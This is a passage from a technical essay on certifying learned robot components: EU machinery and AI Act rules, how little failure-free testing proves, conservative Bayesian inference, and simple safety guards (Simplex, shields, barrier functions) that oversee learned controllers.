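Its argument still has support in the text. The exclusion in recital 55 also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the network's response to a crouching worker. In recital 54, the European Union justifies third-party assessment by the systems' data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a network with frozen weights is still opaque and dependent on data.

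Intertek is less convincing when it treats a fixed network's ability to respond to unfamiliar patterns as a form of evolved behaviour. A light curtain also responds to objects it has never detected before, and its behaviour does not evolve. Intertek is right that the existing standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, were not designed for "non-deterministic logic", but a frozen network is normally deterministic, so non-determinism is not what makes it hard to assess.

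The narrow reading fits the wording better but serves the purpose less well than the broad one. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a manufacturer who self-assesses a frozen person detector is taking a legal risk. An independent assessment is more cautious and also better for safety, because the assumptions behind ordinary software review do not hold for the network, whether or not its weights can change.

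Retraining would still be regulated under the narrow reading. The manufacturer has to include the software updates it foresees, such as new weights every quarter, in its risk assessment. A factory might also retrain the detector in a way the manufacturer did not plan. If this increases a risk enough to require significant new protective measures, the factory has made a "substantial modification" and has to carry out a new conformity assessment before using the machine.

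### What the 2026 Omnibus moved

The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" also affects whether a machine's AI system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU laws and needs third-party assessment. If a frozen detector falls outside "self-evolving behaviour", and nothing else about the machine requires assessment by a notified body, the detector is not high-risk under this article either.

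The AI Act's requirements would originally have applied directly to a high-risk detector, on top of the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For high-risk systems under Section B laws, only Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 of the AI Act now apply in the ordinary way.

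The requirements themselves are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write them into that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements start to apply to high-risk AI in other regulated products.

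EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than eliminate them, but that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. One open question is how the requirement for human oversight will apply. A person can usefully review a system that sorts job applications, but nobody can review a decision to stop an arm within 0.3 seconds. For the detector, the requirement would make more sense as a duty to let workers stop the arm themselves and to have someone review missed detections afterwards.

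Third-party assessment becomes compulsory in January 2027, but the Machinery Regulation may have no AI-specific requirements until August 2028. For just over 18 months, a notified body could therefore have to judge a self-evolving person detector against general safety requirements. Manufacturers can meanwhile rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, where these exist and cover the point. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing before the final vote, advised manufacturers without such standards to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology, because of the risk of liability.

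The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" in the AI Act. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The person detector qualifies. A grasp planner meant only to improve efficiency does not, unless its failure would endanger someone. An effective safety controller helps to keep the planner outside the definition, but a planner that could throw a casting over the fence would count as a safety component. The maintenance predictor becomes one when the factory starts to depend on its warnings. That dependence also moves it to level A2 under TR 5469, although the AI Act gives more weight than TR 5469 to the provider's stated purpose. Even a planner or predictor that counts as a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment.

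### Separate duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates AI models as well as AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article on scope, which lists providers of AI systems and, separately, providers who market general-purpose AI models. Model providers have to keep technical documentation, inform developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its provider also has to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

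These duties concern general-purpose models, so moving machinery to Section B does not change them. They do not apply to a grasping network trained from scratch for one job. When a company puts a general-purpose model into a humanoid, product law covers the robot in its intended use, and model law covers whoever supplies the model. McDermid and colleagues draw a similar division between downstream and upstream safety.

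According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU's AI Office has exclusive power to supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except for those related to products under Annex I. So even if one company made both the humanoid and the model inside it, national authorities would still supervise the humanoid, and the AI Office would deal with the model.

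A robot maker that buys its model may get less help from the supplier than other providers of high-risk AI do. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. That article no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and it is not on the list that the delegated acts must reflect. Unless the Commission adds something similar, the robot maker must rely on the general documentation that model providers must give developers and on whatever access it can negotiate. The general documentation is unlikely to include, for example, how often the model misjudges the distance to a person's hand.

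### The United States and China

The United States does not generally require third-party approval of industrial robots before sale. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots. Manufacturers mostly follow R15.06, the national version of ISO 10218. A learned safety function is therefore not forbidden, but the companies involved may have to defend it to an inspector or a court if somebody is hurt.

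China has adopted earlier editions of ISO 10218 as national standards and is developing separate standards for humanoid robots. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for a humanoid standards system in 2023. A framework followed in 2026, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The framework organises the standards that committees are to write, so it does not itself specify how reliable a learned balance policy must be.

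## How much can testing prove about a learned component?

A few months of testing on one robot can show, without other evidence, that a learned component fails dangerously less than about once in a thousand hours. Testing a large fleet that runs an unchanged network can lower that limit to about once in a million hours, which is just inside PL d. Demonstrating lower rates takes an impractical amount of testing, so engineers need other evidence. For conventional software, they get it by inspecting the design. A notified body assessing a learned person detector has no such design to inspect, so it has to rely more on test results.

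### Hours without a failure

Suppose the detector has a constant but unknown rate of dangerous failures, λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without such a failure is e^(−λn). If λ equals 3/n, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%. After n failure-free hours, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what "95% confidence" means here. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a test this long would end without a failure at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the engineer needs a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test.

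An engineer who starts with no information might treat every failure rate λ as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the probability density for λ is n × e^(−λn). Averaging the chance of another n failure-free hours over this density gives n/(2n), or one half. Bloomfield and Rushby use this rule to show how little testing proves by itself, since a year without a failure gives only even odds of a second failure-free year.

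They also suggest four grades of assurance. The times below are what the 95% bound requires, with robots running around the clock.

| Grade | Failures per hour | One robot | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10⁻³ | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Modest | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| Strong | 10⁻⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |
| Exceptional | 10⁻¹² | 340 million years | 340,000 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby associate the strong grade with fatal accidents in aircraft and cars, and the exceptional grade with claims that general AI could threaten human existence. They call these assignments speculative because the right figure depends on how many systems are in use and what harm they can do. The bin-picking cell needs PL d, so it belongs at the modest grade or slightly above.

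One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the thousand robots would need six and a half months instead of four. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical", which seems too strong for this bound. The bigger problem is that engineers will want to fix what they found, and the fixed detector would have to be tested again as a new one.

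### What makes an hour count

The arithmetic works only if the test hours are a random sample of real use. In the cell, this means entries by actual workers, with crouching, box-carrying and night shifts in their usual proportions.

A team could save time by staging the entries, but even millions of staged entries would prove very little about a worker who crouches, because actors will tend to walk in upright and in good light. With two entries an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour allows one missed worker in two million entries, and showing that the component meets this limit takes six million entries without a miss. That would take eleven years with one actor walking in every minute, or six weeks with a hundred actors in a hundred cells.

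Someone also has to judge correctly whether each outcome was a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines this problem for a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned movements. When the monitor allows a movement, later recordings can show whether it was right. When it blocks one, the car brakes, and a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to work out what would have happened if the movement had gone ahead. In the cell, there is also a risk that a missed worker walks out unhurt and the miss goes unnoticed unless someone reviews the video.

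In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record only the total of four failures. Salako and Muhammad found that estimates based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

Finally, future operation has to resemble past operation. New uniforms or new lamps can break this condition, and retraining breaks it completely. Suppose a manufacturer ships new weights every quarter to a thousand robots. Each version accumulates about 2.2 million hours, enough to support a bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The fleet can run for years without supporting a bound of 10⁻⁶, because the count of hours restarts each quarter.

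Statisticians have developed ways to use test results from one version of a component as evidence about the next. According to Salako and Muhammad, one of these methods assumes that the new version is an improvement. This assumption is hard to defend for a detector, because retraining can cause it to miss things it previously detected.

### Confidence from before the test

Regulators accept claims of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for aircraft software, even though manufacturers do not test it for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first examine the design and how the team built it, until they can justify confidence that few or no faults remain. If they are 95% confident, there is still a 5% chance that the system has faults, and they use testing to examine that possibility.

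Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines the two kinds of evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which nobody can justify for a new system. In CBI, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, such as "95% confident that there are no faults", and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. Bloomfield and Rushby report that n failure-free hours then support expecting about 10n more.

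A simplified calculation shows how much of this comes from the prior. Let p be the prior probability that the system has no faults, and x the chance that a faulty version would survive n hours. After n clean hours, the probability of 10n more is:

(p + (1 − p) × x¹¹) / (p + (1 − p) × x)

With p at 0.95, the least favourable value of x is about 0.78, which gives the assessor at least a 96% probability of 10n further clean hours, however bad the faulty version might be. With p at 0.5 the guarantee falls to about 60%, and with p at zero there is no guarantee. The test adds little to a prediction this far ahead, since an assessor who is 95% sure that there are no faults already has a 95% guarantee before the test starts.

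Bootstrapping reduces the initial testing further. A system may need to run for 10⁹ hours without failure over the lifetime of the whole fleet, but only a few copies run in the first year. If those copies run for 10⁵ hours in total, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to start, given the tenfold multiplier. Eleven robots could complete those hours in less than six weeks. The first year's operation then provides the evidence needed to run a larger fleet in the second year.

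The safety researcher Philip Koopman accepts bootstrapping when there is justified prior confidence, but objects when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. He also points out that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start and operating experience then reduces it. For the bin-picking cell, this means the first factory's workers need adequate protection from the first day, whatever the manufacturer expects to learn from operating the cell there.

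Bloomfield and Rushby think this prior confidence is very hard to get for machine learning, because developers have little control over what a network learns and little ability to inspect it. Choosing the training data carefully is only a limited help. In their example, developers remove race from the training data, but the system uses people's postal codes as a proxy. Similarly, if everyone in a person detector's training images wore an orange vest, the detector might learn to find vests instead of people. It would then score well as long as everyone wore a vest, but miss a visitor without one.

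*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the same distinction. Simple protection software may be free of faults, but self-driving software cannot be expected to be, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. For self-driving software, p in the formula above is therefore zero.

CBI also accepts weaker prior statements. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. But that statement would not help a team that needs a rate of 10⁻⁶. The least favourable prior consistent with it puts the rate just above 10⁻⁶, so no amount of failure-free testing can establish that the target is met. The team needs prior evidence about rates close to its target, which a good score on a few thousand test images does not provide.

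### From frames to people

Developers usually report a detector's accuracy per image, but assessing a safety function requires its rate of dangerous failures per hour. Converting accuracy to that rate depends on how misses group together.

Suppose the detector processes 30 frames a second and misses a visible person in one frame in a thousand. The arm can still stop in time if the detector finds an entering worker in any of the first ten frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. With two entries an hour, the dangerous failure rate would be 2 × 10⁻³⁰ per hour, far lower than any real machine could achieve.

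If the detector instead detects a given worker either in every frame or in none, its accuracy per frame is the same, but it misses one worker in a thousand completely. That is 2 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the limit for PL d. A faster camera would not help, because it would only take more pictures of a worker the network cannot recognise.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a network that misses a worker in one frame is likely to miss the same worker in the next. A team that wants a rate per hour should therefore count each entry as one trial, however many frames it contains.

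False alarms, however, are a reason to make the system less quick to react. At 30 frames a second, the detector processes 108,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 contains a false detection and any detection stops the arm, the arm will stop needlessly about eleven times an hour, and someone will soon try to switch the detector off. Designers therefore often require several detections before the system reacts.

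In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through such a design for an aircraft. A network detects "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and the system alerts the pilots if they are heading into a restricted area. Because the pilots are also watching for signs, a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree divides this limit among the possible causes, which gives the detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

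The detector gets 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. Pai treats the images as independent and uses the binomial distribution to find the highest miss rate per image that keeps the chance of seven or more misses within the limit of one in 5,000. That rate is 12.4%, which he tightens to 10%. He calculates that the team needs at least 26,393 independent samples to check the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points.

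Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that the binomial model is still acceptable for setting requirements, as long as engineers do not use it to verify that the finished system meets them. The argument is only partly convincing. If a network misses each sign either in all of its images or in none, then missing 10% of images means missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. A detector can therefore meet the per-image requirement and still be far from safe enough.

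Pai guards against this by insisting that every requirement, including the original limit per taxi operation, be checked with realistic, correlated data. By the 3/n rule, checking that limit takes about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a missed confirmation, which a project could plausibly collect. The bin-picking cell needs six million entries, because its limit is 400 times stricter and no pilot is watching.

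Even a well-measured miss rate depends on the dataset. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) evaluates a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The statistical uncertainty is small with that many cones, but the paper adds more uncertainty because the developers may not know enough about the dataset's quality. Counting more cones from the same dataset would not reduce this added uncertainty.

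As a partial remedy, *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating the failure probability separately for each situation. If the detector misses one upright worker in ten million and one crouching worker in a thousand, and 1% of entering workers crouch, the overall rate is about one miss in 100,000 entries, and nearly all the misses involve crouching workers. If the factory then raises the bins so that workers crouch a tenth as often, engineers can recalculate the rate without repeating the tests. This works only for situations that the team has thought to separate, and each one needs enough data of its own.

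### What an evaluation of a general-purpose model measures

Evaluations of general-purpose models also produce percentages, but most don't estimate how often something goes wrong in use. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model completed. A red-team result shows whether skilled people could make the model misbehave, given a certain amount of time and access. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the usual ways of testing AI are not statistically valid, because they don't sample tests at random from real use.

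The samples are often small too. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of security risks in office agents built on language models, derives its many test cases from 76 source tasks. Cases from one task tend to succeed or fail together, so *AgentS4D* calculates its error ranges by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, the same precaution as counting entries instead of frames. If a model had no failures on 76 independent tasks, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 4% on its failure rate, and only for tasks like those in the benchmark.

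A jailbreak success rate of 30% can't be compared directly with a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours, because the 30% applies only to attempts by someone trying to cause a failure. If one session in 100,000 contains such an attempt, there will be three successes per million sessions, but if every session contains one, there will be 300,000. Engineers would also need to know how many of those successes lead to harm. For this reason, McDermid and colleagues left open whether such rates are tolerable. The 30% is not a safe upper limit either, because another attacker may find a better method.

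Red teaming is still useful for a person detector, as long as nobody treats the result as a failure rate. Testers could spend a week looking for poses, clothes and lighting that make the detector miss them. This would produce a list of triggering conditions of the kind ISO 21448 asks for. Engineers could then use factory video to find out how often each condition occurs.

That last step requires a usage profile, which states which inputs a system will receive and how often. A factory can build one by recording the cell's inputs for a few months. The hazards of a general-purpose model, however, depend on how people use it, and those uses change as developers adapt it and users find new tasks. A provider with a detailed record of last month's requests might still know little about next year's.

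The problem is worse for general AI in the full sense, because a system that can do most intellectual tasks has no limited set of uses to sample from. Its developers also could not bootstrap their way to confidence if the failure they fear is irreversible, since bootstrapping depends on being able to stop or correct the system after an early failure. This helps explain why developers test for dangerous capabilities instead, which does not require estimating a failure rate.

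### Simulation and fleet data

Many developers of autonomous vehicles would reply that simulation can shorten the 340 years. A thousand computers, each simulating the cell at ten times normal speed, could run three million hours in less than two weeks. Developers could also use importance sampling to concentrate on rare cases. For example, they might make simulated workers crouch a thousand times more often than real ones do, then correct the failure rate for the difference.

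Such a simulation establishes the failure rate in the simulated cell. To apply it to the real cell, engineers need evidence that simulated images affect the network as real ones do, and that simulated workers do the same things as real workers, equally often. The correction for crouching also needs a reliable figure for how often people crouch. Running more simulations will not reveal a failure caused by a reflective jacket if the simulator includes no reflective jackets. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer statistical foundations for this kind of testing, including for claims about simulation fidelity.

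Simulation probably gives more convincing evidence about the arm's stopping distance than about the detector, because engineers can check the simulated distances against known physics and a few hundred measurements.

Data from a real fleet avoids the question of fidelity but creates a circular problem, which *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes. Simulation and supervised driving cannot provide enough data to narrow the uncertainty about a car's safety, so developers have to deploy it at scale, but that uncertainty is also a reason not to deploy it. The paper proposes that developers justify deploying the car with a mixture of validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and safety culture. These requirements are sensible, but the first users still help test whether the car is safe.

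In a factory, unlike on a public road, the manufacturer can install the detector in a thousand cells and leave the light curtains in control. Whenever a curtain stops the arm, a reviewer checks the few seconds of video around the stop to see whether the detector had also found the worker. If the robots run around the clock, the fleet will collect the three million hours in about four months, and no worker will depend on the detector in the meantime.

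This procedure could support a claimed failure rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour for detecting people at the entrance, provided that the weights stay frozen and the next factory resembles the first thousand cells. It would provide weaker evidence about detecting people already inside the cell, whom the curtain no longer detects. It also wouldn't help much with a humanoid that walks through a shared hall, which has no entrance to put a curtain across. There, the team would have to review far more video to find the misses, or add a simpler guard so that safety does not depend on the detector alone.

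## Can a conventional safety system guard a learned controller?

A conventional safety system can guard a learned controller if the system can detect danger without learned perception and has a simple way to make the robot safe. Factory cells usually meet both conditions. Homes and streets usually don't meet the first, because the system can protect only the people it detects, and detecting them there usually requires learned perception.

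### How a guard works

Suppose a cart carries castings from the bin-picking cell down an aisle where people walk, and a learned controller sets its speed and direction. Ten times a second, the cart's computers go through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate to 2 m/s".
2. The guard, a separate and much simpler program, predicts the cart's position and speed after one cycle of that command.
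3. If the cart could still stop in time from there, the guard passes the command to the motors.
4. If it could not, the guard discards the command and a backup takes over. On the cart, the backup is full braking.

The guard has to check one cycle ahead because the cart could otherwise accelerate past the last point where braking would help. Engineers need to assure the guard, the backup and the switch between them, but they make no claim about the learned controller. They can retrain that controller every quarter without changing the case for the guard. If a learned detector performed the safety function, they would have to restart its test hours after each retraining.

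### The speed limit at each distance

If the person ahead is standing still, the cart must be able to stop within the distance d between them. It keeps moving at speed v during the reaction time T, then brakes at a constant rate a:

d ≥ v × T + v² / (2a)

Solving for v gives the highest speed the guard can allow:

v = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT

As in speed and separation monitoring, d must also allow for an approaching person. At walking speed w, that person gets w × (T + v/a) closer before the cart stops. The table assumes a braking rate of 2 m/s² and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, and leaves out allowances for reach and measurement error. An entry of 0.0 means the cart must already be practically stationary.

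| Distance | Person still, no delay | Person still, 0.3 s delay | Person approaching, 0.3 s delay | Person approaching, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 0.0 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.8 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 1.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 4 m | 4.0 m/s | 3.4 m/s | 2.1 m/s | 1.1 m/s |

Slow reactions lower the cart's speed limit most when a person is close. If someone approaches from 2 m away, increasing the delay from 0.3 to 1 second lowers the limit from 1.1 to 0.2 m/s. A guard that waits for a large network to process each image would therefore slow the cart down even if the network were always right. Requiring six detections in a row to suppress false alarms would add about 0.2 seconds of delay at 30 frames a second.

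The limits also depend on how quickly the cart can brake. If oil on the floor halves the braking rate, a cart moving at 2.3 m/s needs 3.3 m to stop instead of 2 m. Engineers have to calculate the limits from a braking rate that the cart can achieve with a full load and worn brakes on the worst floor it may cross.

### Simplex, shields and barrier functions

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, follows the steps above most closely. It pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers understand well. Decision logic switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover. For the cart, this region consists of the speeds and distances that satisfy the braking formula. A drone cannot just brake, so its backup might be a conventional controller that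 hovers and lands. The drawback is that control passes entirely from one controller to the other, so near the limit the cart may alternate between driving normally and braking hard.

Engineers can also work out the permitted actions in advance and build them into a shield. They describe the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each outcome. A program calculates how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state within a given number of steps, and the shield blocks any action for which this probability exceeds a set limit. For example, if driving fast two metres from a person leads to a collision in 3% of cases and driving slowly does so in 0.01%, a shield with a limit of 0.1% permits only slow driving.

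The model grows quickly. With 100 positions and 10 speeds for the cart and 100 positions for one person, it has 100,000 states, and a second person raises this to 10 million. A shield can also get "stuck" in a state where it has no safe action available. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests treating this as an early warning that autonomous control has become risky.

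A control barrier function suits continuous motion and can adjust a command instead of rejecting it. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The guard then permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive constant. (More general versions replace γ × h with another increasing function of h.) The robot may approach the boundary quickly while h is large, but has to slow down as h shrinks. If the inequality always holds, h never falls below h(0) × e^(−γt), which stays above zero, so the robot never reaches the boundary. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the guard normally sends the one closest to the learned controller's proposal.

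Engineers can use h = d − 0.5 to keep the cart at least half a metre from a person standing still. The distance d shrinks at the cart's speed v, so dh/dt is −v and the inequality becomes v ≤ γ × (d − 0.5). With γ set to 1 per second, the limit is 1.5 m/s at 2 m and 0.5 m/s at 1 m. If the learned controller outputs a command of 1.2 m/s, the guard leaves it unchanged at 2 m and reduces it to 0.5 m/s at 1 m.

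γ must be small enough that the brakes can keep the cart within the speed limit. A cart that follows the limit decelerates at γ × v, which is 1.5 m/s² at the 2 m mark and within its capacity. With γ set to 3, the limit at 2 m would be 4.5 m/s, and following it would require 13.5 m/s², nearly seven times what the brakes can do. The mathematical proof would still be correct but would not apply to this cart.

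### Why one simple channel helps more than a second network

A guard also makes it easier to calculate how safe the whole system is. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim it has no faults, and its target was to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

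With two complex channels, engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose 1% of the people who enter a cell are crouching, and each of two person detectors misses 10% of them and nobody else. Even if the detectors' misses among crouching people are independent, both miss 1% of those people, or one in 10,000 of everyone who enters. Multiplying their overall miss rates, which are each one in 1,000, would give one in a million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts the joint failure probability of redundant networks at about ρ × p + p², where p is each network's failure probability and ρ is the correlation between their failures. In this example p is 0.001 and ρ is about 0.1, so the formula also gives about one in 10,000.

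Littlewood and Rushby avoid this difficulty by instead estimating the probability that the simple channel is perfect, meaning that it never fails dangerously, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only when the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. To be conservative, they assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

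Perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. The simple channel either has a fault or does not, so if pA and pB are known, a failure of the complex channel on one demand says nothing about whether the simple one has a fault. The probabilities can then be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB

If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Testing can support the value of pA, since 3,000 representative demands without a failure give 95% confidence in it. Inspection and formal proof can support the value of pB because channel B is simple. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible.

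For a guard that watches a controller continuously, pA becomes a failure rate. If the cart's learned controller proposes a dangerous motion once every 100 hours and pB is 10⁻⁴, the bound is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is the upper limit for PL d. This calculation leaves out hardware failures and anything the guard and the controller share. The bound reflects a one in 10,000 chance that the guard has a fault. If a manufacturer sells a thousand carts and the guard does have a fault, every cart has it.

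### When the multiplication fails

The assessors never know pA and pB exactly, and one piece of evidence can change their estimates of both. If the learned controller fails a test because the team misunderstood a requirement, the team may have designed the guard with the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a conservative value, which doubles the total in the example above to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the team improved both pA and pB to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, improving either channel barely lowers the total, and the team should look for causes that affect both.

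Another method needs no such term but gives a weaker kind of result. If assessors are 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is, they can multiply the two bounds and add the two doubts (5% and 10%) to be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the original argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, so assessors do not always have to argue that the channel is perfect.

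Littlewood and Rushby describe an aircraft incident in which a sound guard failed to help. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system passed on its alarm only if both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers counted as healthy even though its commands no longer reached the pumps. The alarm therefore depended on a diagnosis of the equipment it was meant to check. A cart would have the same weakness if its guard relied on the learned controller for the positions of people.

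In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines flight treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset, as its designers had specified. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Proving the monitor's software correct would not have prevented this, because the designers had chosen the wrong property to monitor. A cart's guard could make a similar mistake if it discarded scanner readings that changed too fast for a walking person and so missed someone running.

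The 1997 incident also shows that a guard can create a hazard by acting when it should not. An unnecessary stop delays the cart by a few seconds, so some false alarms are acceptable. A false alarm would be more serious on a legged robot that falls over when it loses power.

### The guard has to detect the person

Every limit in the braking table depends on d, the distance to the nearest person, so a guard that enforces those limits has to measure d. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if its guard uses no AI to perceive or to act. One of their examples is a drone that has to stay within a fixed volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system can measure the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. If the guard needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, they call the system "unassuredly guarded", however rigorous the rest of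 it is.

The proofs behind shields have the same limitation. The global safety theorem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* applies to a system with perfect perception. One way to allow for perception errors is conformal prediction, which replaces a single estimate with a set of candidates that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A guard could then permit only actions that are safe for every candidate. But the 99% guarantee holds only if the images in use resemble those that engineers used to calibrate the method. A new uniform could invalidate that guarantee, as it could a measured miss rate.

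In a factory, engineers can often avoid the problem with a safety-rated laser scanner. The scanner sweeps a beam across a plane, usually just above the floor, and measures how long the reflections take to return. If anything reflects the beam from inside a predefined zone, the scanner triggers a stop. Like the light curtain, it does not have to identify what it detects. Typical models reach PL d.

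This simple rule works in the factory because the floor is flat, the aisle is normally clear, and the people who enter it are adults on foot whose legs cross the beam. Engineers can treat every unexpected object as a person, because stopping for a stray pallet does little harm. They can also ban situations that the scanner handles badly, such as someone working on a ladder with their feet above the beam.

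A home robot can't treat every object as a person, because if it stopped half a metre from everything, it could never pick up a cup. For the robot to approach a table but avoid the toddler beside it, the guard has to tell them apart, and engineers use learned detectors for that kind of task. A floor-level beam would also miss a hand resting on the table.

Industrial safety scanners also have too short a range for street driving. Their protective zones usually reach less than 10 m, while a car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop. Conventional emergency braking systems have a longer range but cover only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

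### Options when a scanner is not enough

One option is power and force limiting, with limits so strict that the guard does not need to detect where people are. A 200 kg cart moving at 1 m/s has 100 joules of kinetic energy, while a robot arm with a moving mass of 5 kg at 0.5 m/s has about 0.6 joules. The guard can enforce such limits using sensors in the arm's joints, without a camera. This could make a light domestic arm acceptable around people, but it would not help a robot that lifts residents out of bed, because that task needs a lot of force close to a person.

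Engineers can also redesign the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an autonomous shuttle bus, which would need much less perception on an isolated track than in traffic. In a factory, fixed sensors could supplement those on the robot. Deepu Talla of Nvidia, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, compares this to air traffic control. Nvidia sells hardware for such systems, but the suggestion is sensible for a building whose owner controls the layout, though much less practical for a private home.

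A third option is to combine different kinds of perception. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does this for driverless freight trains, pairing a conventional image-processing channel with a neural-network channel. It tests whether the channels fail independently by comparing the pixels essential to each channel's decisions. If the test succeeds, it multiplies their probabilities of missing an obstacle to estimate how often both will miss it. The calculation leaves out conditions that affect both channels, because at least one channel is expected to detect them and report a fault.

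The argument depends heavily on that expectation, and Bloomfield and Rushby are sceptical of such claims in general. They think engineers can justify modest confidence in independence but have no feasible way to validate it, for the same reason that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Even if two channels use different pixels, both may miss a person in dark clothes against a dark wall.

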